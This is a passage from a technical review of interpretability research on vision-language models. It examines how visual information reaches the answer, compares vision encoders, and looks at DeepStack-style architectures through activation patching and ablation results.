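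Logit lens results can be misread in a similar way. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* reports that LLaVA's visual tokens become increasingly interpretable in vocabulary terms across layers. The tokens may be gaining meaning, or they may just be moving towards the coordinates that the output matrix uses.

### Which encoder keeps concepts in place

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, built another nine-model grid that crosses CLIP, DINOv2 and I-JEPA with Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. All three encoders take 224-pixel images and produce 256 patch tokens, so resolution and token count can't explain differences between them, although I-JEPA is a larger model.

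With ordinary training, they found Venhoff and colleagues' late alignment in both Gemma models, but LLaMA's visual tokens never aligned. They infer that LLaMA's internal space is harder for a connector to reach. However, the autoencoders for Gemma and LLaMA come from different projects, and the error again isn't adjusted for length. In Krojer and colleagues' grid, most visual tokens in the closely related LLaMA3-8B were interpretable, and some had lengths above 100,000, compared with at most about 1,000 in OLMo. The LLaMA result may therefore be another artifact of the measuring tool.

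Their own method, VISTA, adds a second training objective that pushes the connector to produce visual tokens the text autoencoders can reconstruct. For the concepts most active in each image, Kravets and colleagues then checked whether the most active visual token lay inside the object's labelled box. These are the shares that did:

| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
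| I-JEPA | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| CLIP | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

DINOv2 scores highest with every language model, and its score hardly varies between them. CLIP's score triples with Gemma-2-9B, so the size of DINOv2's lead over CLIP depends on the language model, or on chance in a single training run.

Karamcheti and colleagues' DINOv2 model was nevertheless poor at writing box coordinates. Evidently a VLM can have well-localised visual tokens and still report locations poorly, though the recipes differ too.

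Kravets and colleagues supported the localisation scores with interventions. They added the feature direction for one object, such as "dog", to the patches showing another, and a language model scored the resulting description from 0 to 2. With Gemma-2-2B, DINOv2 averaged 1.46, I-JEPA 0.81 and CLIP 0.18. This is causal evidence that the backbone uses these directions at those positions in models trained with the extra objective. Without that objective, the DINOv2 model scored 0.06. If ordinary training produces visual tokens with larger norms, an intervention of the same size may be too weak, so the low score doesn't show that the directions have no role there.

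### Two Prismatic models and the text-alignment claim

The Prismatic release allows a narrower comparison. In *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, Billa (2026) studied why VLMs fail to use information that probes can find in their activations. Billa compared two Prismatic models that have the same connector design, Vicuna 7B backbone and training recipe but different vision encoders, DINOv2 in one and SigLIP in the other.

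Billa's alignment score asks whether the image features vary along directions in which text also varies. Take the directions u₁, u₂ and so on along which the connector's output varies most, and let λₖ be the variance along uₖ. With Σ as the covariance matrix of the text representations, the score is

$$\rho_k=\frac{u_k^{\top}\Sigma\,u_k}{\lambda_k}$$

which is the text variance along uₖ divided by the image variance. A score near 0 means that the images vary where text hardly does. For the leading direction, the score was 0.034 with DINOv2 and 0.83 with SigLIP. Of the top 100 directions, 53 scored below 0.5 with DINOv2 and 14 with SigLIP.

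Billa also trained probes on the connector's output and on the backbone's final layer:

| Probe accuracy (%), connector → final layer | DINOv2 | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Object category | 79.2 → 79.2 | 80.4 → 81.9 |
| Object count | 59.4 → 61.4 | 59.8 → 64.7 |
| Object size | 67.9 → 68.8 | 66.9 → 69.9 |
| Spatial spread | 46.5 → 48.7 | 45.9 → 48.1 |
| Words in the caption | 63.7 → 66.4 | 65.7 → 66.3 |

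Counting improves by 4.9 points with SigLIP and 2.0 with DINOv2. But each accuracy varies by about 1.5 points between random splits of the data, so if those errors are independent, the 2.9-point difference in gains is no larger than its typical variation between splits. Spatial spread improves equally with both encoders, and caption words improve more with DINOv2.

Billa's ablation gave a clearer result. Removing the 53 poorly aligned directions from DINOv2's features reduced the backbone's prediction loss by 11.1%, while removing 47 well-aligned ones changed it by less than 0.1%. The poorly aligned directions seem to interfere with predicting text, but they may also carry information that other tasks need. Billa could check this by repeating the ablation on box drawing.

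Billa concludes that the bottleneck is the backbone's "scoring rule", the way it learned in training to turn activations into word probabilities, rather than the encoder or connector. The Prismatic pair can't establish this because the two models have different encoders but the same training objective. The support comes from a speech model whose accuracy at naming a speaker's emotion rose from 17.3% to 61.8% after fine-tuning on that task. This result shows that the right objective can make information usable, but not that the objective explains the difference between DINOv2 and SigLIP.

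The two models differ in more than the encoder's text alignment, which the paper describes as their only difference. SigLIP is also the larger encoder and was trained on far more images. Vicuna was trained separately in each model, so the final language backbones differ too.

LLaVA-1.5 also counts against the text-alignment explanation. Its CLIP encoder learned from captions, yet its leading direction scored 0.013, lower than DINOv2's. If learning from text produced high scores, we would expect CLIP to have a high score too, although LLaVA-1.5 has a different history from the Prismatic pair.

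The score also mixes direction with scale. Making every visual token five times as long would divide every ρ by 25, turning 0.83 into 0.033 with no change in direction. Yet Vicuna normalises each vector before a layer processes it, so the change in length might have little effect on the model. Krojer and colleagues found that DINOv2 produced the longest visual tokens with all three of their backbones, so this is a practical concern.

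A better test of text alignment would use Liu, Zhang and colleagues' matched CLIP and DINO encoders. Matching the overall variance of image and text features first would remove the scale problem.

### What frozen backbones and captions leave untested

Most VLM builders train the backbone, which changes it in the ways described for Prismatic and Cambrian-1. In Qwen2-VL, whose backbone was trained on images, a visual token's similarity to its own input falls from 0.96 to 0.10 through the layers. The visual tokens in the grid may therefore stay nearly constant across layers only when the backbone is frozen. Krojer and colleagues trained the backbone in only one of their nine encoder-backbone pairs.

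Captioning an image also differs from answering a question about it, because a caption can mention whatever is easiest to recognise, while a question may require one particular count or comparison. The grid can't show whether the backbones would find that detail in the same way. It also doesn't include connectors such as the Perceiver resampler, whose tokens don't correspond to single image regions that the judge could check.

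The biggest gap is causal, since Krojer and colleagues say they don't know whether the labels reflect information that affects the output. They tried deleting interpretable and uninterpretable tokens to compare the effects on captions, but some backbones behaved strangely and they left the results out. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* found that removing an object's tokens reduced LLaVA's accuracy at identifying it by over 70%. LLaVA therefore depends on those tokens, but it might use something in them other than what the label describes.

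Activation patching on the nine grid models could settle this. An experimenter would take pairs of images that differ in one object, such as a cat and a dog on the same sofa. They would then copy into the cat image only the part of the dog's tokens that lies along the difference between the text vectors for "dog" and "cat". If this changed the captions to "dog" in all nine models, and random directions of the same size did not, that would be evidence of a shared mechanism.

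## Two routes by which visual information reaches the answer

A vision-language model produces its answer at the last position in the sequence, so information about the image has to get there. The last token can attend to the visual tokens itself (the *direct* route), or it can get the information from question tokens that have attended to them (the *text-mediated* route). Researchers studying LLaVA-1.5 reached opposite conclusions about which route it uses.

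### Two knockout studies that disagree

The evidence for the direct route comes from *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, which applied attention knockout to 100 photographs with questions such as "What is on the bed?" Blocking the last token from attending to the object's tokens and their immediate neighbours in layers 15 to 24 cut accuracy to 82% of its original level. Blocking it in all layers cut accuracy to 67%.

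*Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) found the text-mediated route instead. The researchers tested four LLaVA models on six types of question from GQA, blocking attention in windows of nine layers and measuring how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking the last token's attention to the image mostly made little difference, while blocking its attention to the question lowered the probability by up to about 30%.

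Blocking the flow of information from the image to the question tokens had the largest effect. It lowered the probability of the answer by about 60% on average in the first few layers and, for four of the six question types, by about another 21% around layer 10. Blocking patches outside the relevant objects caused most of the early loss, and blocking patches showing those objects caused most of the later loss. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the question tokens first receive general information about the image and then details of the relevant objects.

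The two results are more compatible than they look. In the first study, two thirds of the correct answers stayed correct under the strongest block, so the information must have had another route. The studies also used different questions. Three of Zhang and colleagues' six question types list the possible answers, as in "wood or metal?", and others ask for comparisons or locations.

### Patching one group of tokens at a time

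In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to find out which route a model normally uses. Each test has two images and one question. For example, one image shows a circle, the other shows a square in the same place, and the question asks for the shape.

The experimenter copies activations at the visual tokens, the question tokens or the last token from the square run into the circle run. Because the question is identical in both runs, the activations at its tokens can differ only because of information from the image. If copying the question-token activations changes the answer to "square", the model was using shape information from those tokens.

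The restoration score measures how far the answer moves. Let x be the original image, x̃ the other image and ỹ the correct answer for x̃. Then

$$\text{restoration}=\frac{p_{\text{patched}}-p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{other}}-p_{\text{original}}}$$

where each p is the probability that the model gives to ỹ: on the original image, on the other image, or on the original image after patching.

Suppose "square" has a probability of 0.02 on the circle image and 0.92 on the square image. If patching raises it to 0.47 on the circle image, the score is (0.47 − 0.02)/(0.92 − 0.02) = 0.5. Salazar and colleagues used only pairs for which the model answered correctly on both images.

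They tested three tasks: recognising an object, giving the position of one object relative to another, and locating an object within the image. Each task had simple coloured shapes and more natural images. In one version of the test, they patched the question tokens in every layer but left the visual tokens alone, so the two sources disagreed. These are the percentages of answers that followed the question tokens in three sizes of Qwen3-VL, with nearly all the rest following the visual tokens:

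| | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, shapes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recognition, natural | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Relations, shapes | 98.0 | 79.5 | 100 |
| Relations, natural | 91.4 | 98.7 | 99.1 |
| Localization, shapes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Localization, natural | 89.9 | 85.1 | 94.1 |

Recognition uses the direct route and spatial relations use the text-mediated one. Patching one layer at a time in the 4B model gave the same result. For relations, the visual tokens determined the answer in early layers, the question tokens in middle layers, and the last token in later layers. For recognition, patching the question tokens had no effect at any layer.

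Localization uses different routes for synthetic shapes and natural scenes. Salazar and colleagues suggest that this is because natural scenes contain distracting objects, so the model has to pick out the right object before locating it. However, the two tests also differ in other ways. The shape pairs move one object to any of four positions, while the natural pairs are mirror images whose answers are always "left" or "right". For shapes, the scoring also considered only the four permitted answers. Without that restriction, the 4B model's first choice was "center" for 184 of the 400 unaltered images. Adding distracting shapes to the synthetic images would test the distraction explanation more directly.

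The prompt can also change the route. When the question listed the possible shapes, recognition in the 4B model became largely text-mediated, though accuracy stayed about the same. Rewording the questions without listing answers didn't change the main route in any task. Each listed option may give the model a place to record whether that option matches the image. A prompt listing words that aren't possible answers would help test this.

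The prompt result largely reconciles the two knockout studies. The study that found a direct route used open questions about objects, while many of the questions Zhang and colleagues used listed options or involved spatial relations.

A restoration score of zero doesn't necessarily mean that a route contributes nothing, because probabilities change very little when a model is confident. If the correct answer leads the alternative by 10 logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities), halving that lead raises the alternative's probability only from about 0.00005 to 0.007. The question tokens could therefore contribute to recognition with almost no effect on the score. Reporting changes in logits as well would reveal such a contribution.

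### What a model can do when a route is blocked

Salazar and colleagues also blocked each route in Qwen3-VL-4B. These are the changes in accuracy on natural images, in points:

| Blocked attention | Recognition | Relations | Localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token to image | +1.4 | −1.5 | +3.6 |
| Question to image | −2.7 | −34.9 | −18.3 |
| Last token to question | +2.1 | −1.5 | −1.6 |

Blocking the direct route did not reduce recognition accuracy, even though patching had shown that recognition normally depends on that route. The model evidently used the question tokens instead.

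A second experiment supports this. It replaced the image with random noise and gave the question tokens their activations from the real image. Qwen3-VL-4B recognised every shape and 82% of the natural objects, or 92% of them with a black image instead of noise. The question tokens therefore hold the object's identity even when the model normally reads it from elsewhere.

Knockouts show what a model can do without a route, but patching between two ordinary images is better evidence of what it normally does. For example, *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) used knockouts in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2 so that visual information could reach the generated words only through the question. Salazar and colleagues cite the study as showing that the question tokens hold enough information to describe the image. That shows that the models can use the text-mediated route, but not that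 they normally rely on it.

It is less clear whether models also fall back from the text-mediated route to the direct one. Blocking the question from the image lowered accuracy on shape relations by only 10.5 points, although 98% of answers had followed the question tokens under patching. The models may have switched to the direct route, or the information may have passed through the special tokens that the chat format adds around the question, which Salazar and colleagues left unblocked.

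### Two other model families

InternVL3.5-4B showed the same pattern as Qwen3-VL in the patching experiments, with somewhat lower restoration from the question tokens. LLaVA-1.5-7B mostly showed it too, but used the text-mediated route for localization even with simple shapes. Its knockout results are consistent with this, since blocking the question from the image lowered its localization score by 49.5 points, compared with 5.5 points for blocking the last token from the image.

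LLaVA-1.5's recognition results are harder to explain. Patching indicates that it uses the direct route, but blocking the question tokens' access to the image lowered its shape recognition from 100% to 24.5%, the same as its score with no image. The block may have disrupted the question tokens in some other way. Or these tokens may carry information that the last token needs but that patching can't detect because it is the same for both images, such as the fact that a shape is present.

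LLaVA-1.5 also provides almost no evidence about relations between simple shapes. It answered 28.5% of those questions correctly, compared with 24.8% without the image.

### Counting circuits

Counting black dots seems to use the direct route, at least in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In Che and colleagues' patching experiment, control of the answer passed from the visual tokens to the last prompt token, and patching the question tokens had a negligible effect.

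They then patched the model's 784 attention heads one by one and found 43 (5.5%) that moved the answer by more than a set threshold. They interpreted these heads with HeadLens, which adapts the logit lens to the output of a single head. The heads that attend strongly to the image and produce number words are mainly in layers 18 to 24. Later heads attend mostly to text, and their outputs closely match the final count. The most important head, in layer 26, gives only 3% of its attention to the image, but its top HeadLens word was the correct count 55% of the time.

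Other tasks share some of these heads. Che and colleagues listed the 20 most important heads for each task and measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Counting had an overlap of more than a third with reasoning-heavy tasks, where a third means ten shared heads. Naming colours shared very few heads with any other task.

Only LLaVA-1.5 lacked this handover to the last prompt token, but it counted dots so poorly that patching had little successful counting to trace. Che and colleagues also fine-tuned it on simple synthetic images, which improved its counting. If the handover appears in the fine-tuned version, the original architecture can support it and the original model lacked the necessary training. The fine-tuning also directed attention towards the objects in two layers, so the best comparison would use a model fine-tuned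 without that attention guidance.

### The same task as an image and as text

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of a task within the same model. For example, a counting question comes with either a picture of objects or a list of their names. The other four tasks cover arithmetic, spatial order, facts about people and landmarks, and sentiment. The models are Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B.

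For the image and text versions of each task, Nikankin and colleagues estimated how much every attention head and neuron affected the answer. They kept the smallest set that preserved over 80% of the model's performance. On average, the sets contained 7% of the components for text and 15% for images, which take up more positions. The image and text sets for a task overlapped by 18% on average, where 0% is the score for random sets of the same size and 100% is the score for identical sets. The overlap was near zero where the model processes the picture or list, 12% at the question and 38% at the last token.

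Different components can still do the same job. When Nikankin and colleagues exchanged components between the two sets, performance stayed high for those at the question or the last token, but fell to the level of random components for those that process the picture or list. The two versions therefore seem to need different processing at first but interchangeable processing later. This is a good reason to define a shared mechanism by its causal role, since comparing only which heads each version uses would have missed the similarity even within one model.

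They also found that visual tokens become more similar to the matching text in later layers, perhaps too late to help the model process the question. Copying visual tokens from late layers back into earlier ones raised accuracy on image tasks by 4.6 points on average, closing about 32% of the gap with text. They chose the best pair of layers for each case, which may exaggerate the gain. The same procedure helped text less in 79% of cases, though text accuracy started higher and so had less room to improve.

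### Locating and marking objects

Two more candidates concern how a model handles a particular object. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, studied how LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5-8B draw boxes around objects. When they copied an object's visual tokens into the surrounding positions, the models drew correspondingly larger boxes. They conclude that the outline of the object's tokens determines the box, largely regardless of how the tokens inside it are arranged.

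The shuffling results support this for LLaVA-1.5 but less so for InternVL3.5. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled the tokens inside each object, LLaVA-1.5-7B's localization score stayed at 35.3. InternVL3.5's score fell from 72.6 to 37.7, although it still named the objects as well as before.

In InternVL3.5, the small copy of the whole image matters more than the more detailed tiles, at least for localization. Removing the object from the small copy lowered the localization score by 36.4 points, while removing it from the tiles lowered it by 9.7.

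In both families, only a few attention heads had large effects, and the heads that mattered most for naming objects were mostly different from those that mattered most for locating them. But disabling the naming heads also badly damaged the models' ability to locate objects, which suggests that the models identify an object before locating it. This fits Salazar and colleagues' explanation of why natural scenes need the text-mediated route.

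In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) put the question before the image so that visual tokens could attend to it. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the tokens of objects relevant to the question acquired a common direction in activation space. Adding this direction to an irrelevant object, or subtracting it from a relevant one, changed about 60% of counting answers and nearly all answers to yes-or-no and spatial questions. Random directions of the same size had less effect. A direction found with one task usually worked on the others, although the one from spatial questions did not transfer well to counting. The interventions covered 15 layers at once, so they don't show in which layers the model normally adds the direction.

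This kind of marking can't happen when the image comes first, because tokens attend only to earlier ones. If the text-mediated route exists mainly to pick out the relevant object, putting the question first might cause more information about spatial relations to take the direct route. This would be easy to test on existing models.

### Predictions for a controlled set

Each candidate can now be stated as a claim about every model in a controlled set, together with a result that would refute it:

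| Candidate | Found so far in | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Open recognition uses the direct route | Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, LLaVA-1.5 | In one variant, patching the question tokens changes the named object |
| Spatial relations use the text-mediated route | the same three | In one variant, patching the question tokens leaves the answer unchanged |
| Counts pass to the last prompt token | Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 | One variant counts well without this handover |
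| Images and text share later processing | Qwen2-VL, Pixtral, Gemma 3 | In one variant, exchanged question components do no better than random ones |
| The extent of an object's tokens sets its box | LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3.5 | In one variant, the box stays the same when the tokens spread |
| The question marks relevant objects | Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 | In one variant, the marking direction works no better than a random one |

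Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens tend to resemble middle-layer text. This tendency is also a candidate, but it still needs a causal test.

As with the encoder swaps, each test should use questions that every variant answers correctly and should repeat any surprising result with new random seeds.

Both routes appear in Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-1.5, which is evidence that the routes are general, because these models have different encoders, resolutions and training data. The routes also can exist without any feature that one of the models lacks, such as DeepStack, which is absent from LLaVA-1.5. But all three models place visual tokens in the backbone's input and use a two-layer connector, so comparing them can't show whether the routes need either feature.

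The model families are also not fully independent, since InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL both have Qwen3 backbones. Every model in which Che and colleagues found the counting handover has a Qwen backbone, while LLaVA-1.5, in which they did not find it, has a Vicuna backbone. The handover might therefore depend on the Qwen models' text training, on the larger multimodal datasets, or on something else that LLaVA-1.5 lacks. Training two VLMs that differ only in their backbone, one with Vicuna and one with Qwen, would test the first explanation.

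The same problem affects comparisons of layer numbers. The most important heads for localization are in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA-1.5 and layers 16 to 22 of InternVL3.5. These models differ in encoder, token merging, tiling, backbone and data, and any of these could explain why the heads are in different layers.

Comparing two VLMs that differ in one design choice could also explain why Nikankin and colleagues found so little overlap between image and text components. The models could use the same encoder and training questions, but one would have a frozen backbone and the other a trainable one. If training the backbone on images creates separate image components, the overlap should be higher in the frozen model. If the overlap is equally low in both models, the separation probably comes from the inputs.

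Kyutai's matched pair could test whether the two routes depend on visual tokens in the input. The pair's cross-attention model passes image features to the question tokens and the last token through separate layers, so an experimenter can replace the features for either group alone. If spatial relations still depend on what the question tokens receive, and open recognition on what the last token receives, then neither route requires visual tokens in the input.

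## DeepStack-style models and the limits of explaining by architecture

DeepStack lies somewhere between token input and cross-attention. It places visual tokens in the language backbone's input, then adds more image features to them at several deeper layers. Qwen3-VL uses it, while InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-1.5 do not, so DeepStack is a tempting explanation whenever Qwen3-VL works differently from those models.

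### Three versions of one design

Meng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepStack*, wanted sharper images without longer input sequences. Their model encodes a 336-pixel version of the image as 576 visual tokens and places them in the input as usual. It also encodes a 672-pixel version, which gives four times as many feature vectors, and sorts these into four groups of 576. The model adds one group to the visual tokens after each of the first four layers:

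$$h_i=\mathrm{Layer}_i(h_{i-1})+x_i$$

Here hᵢ denotes the activations at the visual tokens after layer i, and xᵢ is the group of image vectors added there. Each added vector comes from the same part of the image as the token it is added to. The backbone therefore receives 2,880 image vectors in 576 positions.

With LLaVA-1.5's training data, a frozen CLIP encoder and Vicuna 7B, this raised the DocVQA score from LLaVA-1.5's 28.1 to 39.1. Meng and colleagues then separated the extra detail from the extra entry points, using the smaller Phi-3 backbone. These are averages over seven benchmarks for versions that all use 576 positions:

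| | Features from the 336-pixel image | With 672-pixel features added |
|---|---|---|
| Input only | 49.1 | 49.4 |
| Input and deeper layers | 49.1 | 51.1 |

Adding visual features at deeper layers helped only when they carried extra detail. At this sequence length, extra detail helped much less when it all entered at the input. The interaction between depth and detail is 1.7 points. However, each score seems to come from a single run, and the input-only version with extra detail needs a wider connector. Putting all 2,880 vectors in the input as separate visual tokens removed the difference, with an average score of 51.0. DeepStack's main advantage over that version is therefore its shorter sequence.

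Later models kept the deeper entry points but changed what goes through them:

| | Original DeepStack | Qwen3-VL | Granite Vision 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper entries | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Where they enter | first four layers | first three layers | every third layer, from 3 to 21 |
| What they carry | a sharper version of the image | features from earlier encoder layers | features from earlier encoder layers, then regrouped final features |
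| Connectors | one, shared | one per entry | several |

In the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, adding DeepStack to an internal 15-billion-parameter model raised its average score from 74.7 to 76.0. STEP3-VL's developers found no meaningful benefit from DeepStack. IBM's Granite Vision has a SigLIP encoder and a Granite backbone, according to *granite4 vision*, a documentation page for vLLM, which is software that runs language models. Its training data are also unusual. IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* describes a focus on tables, charts and extracting fields such as invoice numbers.

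Visual features added at later layers can interfere with activation patching. If an experimenter patches Granite's visual tokens at layer 10, the model still adds features of the original image at layers 12, 15, 18 and 21. A weak effect could then be due to these features, so the experimenter has to replace them too.

### The depth at which a model reads text

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, used architecture to explain where in the backbone a model reads text from an image. They took photographs containing signs, labels and screens, and made a copy of each with the text painted out. At every layer, they subtracted the copy's activations from the original's and found the directions u₁, u₂ and so on along which these differences varied most. They then removed the top N directions at one layer while the model answered questions about other photographs:

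$$h'=h-\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h\cdot u_i)\,u_i$$

If the model can no longer read the text, its reading depended on something along those directions at that layer. As a control, Steinberg and Gal painted out boxes that contained no text. Removing the resulting directions lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

They conclude that text reading is most sensitive at about half depth in DeepStack models and at 6 to 25% of depth in models that take the image only at the input. Qwen3-VL represents the DeepStack models, and Phi-4-multimodal and InternVL3.5-4B represent the others. They argue that the early layers of a DeepStack model are occupied with combining the incoming features, which delays text reading until the middle layers.

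The paper's own results don't fit this well. The table gives the depth of the largest drop on three benchmarks, with the size of the drop in points:

| | EgoTextVQA (photographs) | OCRBench | InfoVQA (infographics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, DeepStack | 50% (70) | 83% (31) | 11% (22) |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, DeepStack | 93% (62) | 93% (20) | 93% (72) |
| Phi-4, input only | 25% (44) | 3% (4) | 31% (18) |
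| InternVL3.5-4B, input only | 6% (75) | 6% (69) | 49% (29) |

Qwen3-VL-2B peaks near the end of the network on every benchmark, but Qwen3-VL-4B peaks at 50%, 83% or 11% depth depending on the benchmark. InternVL's peak on infographics is almost exactly where the explanation predicts a DeepStack model's would be. Steinberg and Gal acknowledge that the most sensitive layer moves with the type of text, but say it stays within a general range that the architecture sets. The peaks here move by more than the difference between the two architectures' ranges.

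The best support for the half-depth figure comes from Qwen3-VL-8B, which peaks at layer 17 of 36 on photographs, one layer before the 4B model's peak at layer 18. The two models agree closely despite having different encoders and widths. But they also have the same number of layers and much the same training, so DeepStack may not be the reason.

### What the removal may be damaging

A late peak may reflect writing the answer rather than reading the text. Steinberg and Gal removed the directions from every token, including the answer tokens as the model generated them, so Qwen3-VL-2B might have read the text earlier and then been unable to write it down. They suggest that its late peak reflects preparation for output. Removing the directions only at the visual tokens would help separate reading from writing.

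InternVL's early peak is a problem for a different reason, because removing directions there damages the model's vision more generally. Removing a single direction at layer 2 lowered the model's score on EmbSpatial, a test of spatial understanding, from 69.2 to 25.0, and removing five lowered it to 4.0. Damage this severe could by itself explain why the model reads text poorly.

Removing five directions across layers 19 to 22 was much more selective. Text reading fell by 73 points, but the spatial score fell only to 65.5 and counting barely changed. Steinberg and Gal treat these layers as a control and take the small side effects as a sign that the text bottleneck lies elsewhere. I think the selective loss instead suggests that InternVL has a text-specific stage just past the middle of the network, much like Qwen3-VL-4B. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because this removal covered four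 layers and the early one covered only one.

In Qwen3-VL-4B, removing the text directions at layers 17 to 19 even raised the counting score from 91.4% to 95.7%, which Steinberg and Gal attribute to less competition between text and other visual information. The gain needs replication because their tables give inconsistent results for similar tests. When five directions are removed at layer 19, one table shows a counting score of 96.2% and another shows a gain of 0.2 points.

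Even a clear difference in depth wouldn't establish its cause, since the families differ in encoder, backbone and training data. InternVL3.5-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B are the closest pair because both have 36-layer Qwen3 backbones, but their encoders, tiling and data still differ. Qwen2.5-VL would be a useful addition because it comes from the same developers as Qwen3-VL but doesn't use DeepStack. If it also peaked near half depth on photographs, that would count against the architectural explanation.

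### Showing each entry a different image

Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, tested directly what each entry does. They took 64 photographs with two objects each and made a red and a blue version of each object. For each object, they replaced its features at either the input entry or all the deeper entries, first with those from the red version and then with those from the blue. The remaining entries kept the original photograph's features. Each time, they asked the model what colour the object was.

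These are the percentages of answers that changed to blue in four of the nine checkpoints:

| | Red to blue at the input | Red to blue at the deeper entries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74 | 0 |
| Granite Vision 4.1 | 19 | 27 |
| Original DeepStack | 5 | 63 |

Answers about the other object changed in at most 4 of 128 cases, so the effect was specific to the recoloured object. The other five checkpoints were three more sizes of Qwen3-VL and two Cosmos3 models, which NVIDIA developed from Qwen3-VL. All five followed the input. The results are good evidence that the pattern is stable within the Qwen line, but they are not seven independent tests of the design because the seven models are related.

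Differences in what the deeper entries carry could explain the reversal. In original DeepStack, they supply four times as many vectors as the input, from a sharper image. In Qwen3-VL, they supply less-processed features on the same grid. The result held when Du and colleagues rescaled the changes to match, so the size of the change isn't the whole explanation. They point out that the connectors, entry depths and training also differ, so the experiment can't identify the cause.

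Qwen3-VL's deeper entries have some influence, even though they changed no answers. In the 32B model, they shifted the log odds of "blue" over "red" by 1.3 more for the recoloured object than for the other object. The input entry shifted the log odds by about 21.

The deeper features also have more influence when the input is less clear. In a test with striped shapes, conflicting deeper features switched 20% of the 32B model's answers when the input was sharp and 81% when it was slightly blurred. Without a conflict, the model answered every question correctly at that level of blur. A conflict test on clean images can therefore make an entry look unimportant even though it has a large effect under slightly different conditions.

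### Making up for a degraded input

Du and colleagues also degraded the image at one entry or both, this time without any conflict. If a model loses much less when only the input is degraded than when both are, the clean deeper features are making up the difference. The losses are in points, and the models answered by naming the attribute or writing out the text:

| | Both degraded | Input degraded | Deeper entries degraded |
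|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes, Qwen3-VL-8B | 50 | 42 | 3 |
| Stripes, Qwen3-VL-32B | 50 | 2 | 0 |
| Short text, Qwen3-VL-32B | 41 | 41 | 0 |
| DocVQA, Qwen3-VL-8B | 52 | 50 | 3 |
| DocVQA, Qwen3-VL-32B | 46 | 45 | 0 |
| Relative position, Granite | 45 | 5 | 48 |

On stripes, the same blur lowered both Qwen models' scores by 50 points. Clean deeper features recovered 48 of those points in the 32B model and 8 in the 8B model. The difference has a 95% interval from 27 to 55 points, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation, but the difference could still be specific to these two checkpoints. The models also differ in training, since the Qwen team credits the performance of its 2B to 8B models to training on the outputs of stronger models. Running the same test on the other Qwen3-VL sizes would show whether recovery increases steadily with model size, although the 2B and 4B models also have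 a smaller encoder.

The 32B model's deeper entries recovered nothing on short text, so their role depends on the task as well. On DocVQA, the Qwen models apparently read documents almost entirely from the input entry. This makes Steinberg and Gal's explanation, that the deeper features determine where text reading happens, less likely. The deeper features might still have shaped the backbone during training. Zeroing the deeper entries in Qwen3-VL-4B and repeating the layer-by-layer removal would test their direct effect.

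An entry can also determine the model's answer when the entries conflict, even if the model doesn't need that entry to answer correctly. On questions about object attributes in 1,000 new GQA images, original DeepStack scored 79.5% with both the input and deeper entries, 77.9% with the deeper entries set to zero and 76.1% with the input set to zero, so either was nearly enough on its own. The deeper entries mattered more for documents, where removing them lowered the DocVQA score by 9.5 points in exploratory runs.

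As with models that have several encoders, the result depends on what value replaces the input entry. Granite scored 11.7% with the entry set to zero and 69.8% with it set to its average over other images, while original DeepStack scored 76.1% with zeros and 29.4% with the average. Testing only zeros would therefore suggest that Granite needs its input entry more than original DeepStack does, and testing only the average would suggest the opposite.

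Before scoring the new images, Du and colleagues used the recovery results to predict which entries each model could lose. When they replaced entries with zeros, five of six predictions held, and the one for Granite failed. Measurements on a checkpoint were therefore fairly informative about which entry it needed, which its DeepStack design alone would not have revealed. A shared architecture doesn't determine a component's role, so a role found in Qwen3-VL-8B should be tested again even in Qwen3-VL-32B.

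### Training runs that would separate the causes

To find out whether these differences come from the interface, the data or chance, an experimenter could train five versions of LLaVA-1.5 with the same frozen CLIP encoder and Vicuna 7B:

1. Ordinary features at the input only.
2. Ordinary features at the input, repeated after each of the first four layers.
3. Ordinary features at the input and sharper ones after the first four layers, as in original DeepStack.
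4. Ordinary and sharper features joined at the input, with nothing deeper.
5. Ordinary features at the input and intermediate encoder features after the first three layers, as in Qwen3-VL.

Training each version on both LLaVA-1.5's and Cambrian-1's instruction data, with three random seeds, would take 30 runs. The encoder should stay frozen because the effect of training it depends on the design. In Meng and colleagues' Phi-3 experiments, training the encoder lowered the average score by 0.6 points without DeepStack and raised it by 1.3 points with DeepStack.

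Versions 3 and 4 have the same image detail but different entry points. If text reading peaks later in version 3 than in version 4 with every seed and both datasets, the deeper entry points are probably delaying it. If the peak moves with the instruction data instead, the data are more likely the cause. If the peak's depth varies as much between seeds as between versions, it is specific to the checkpoint.

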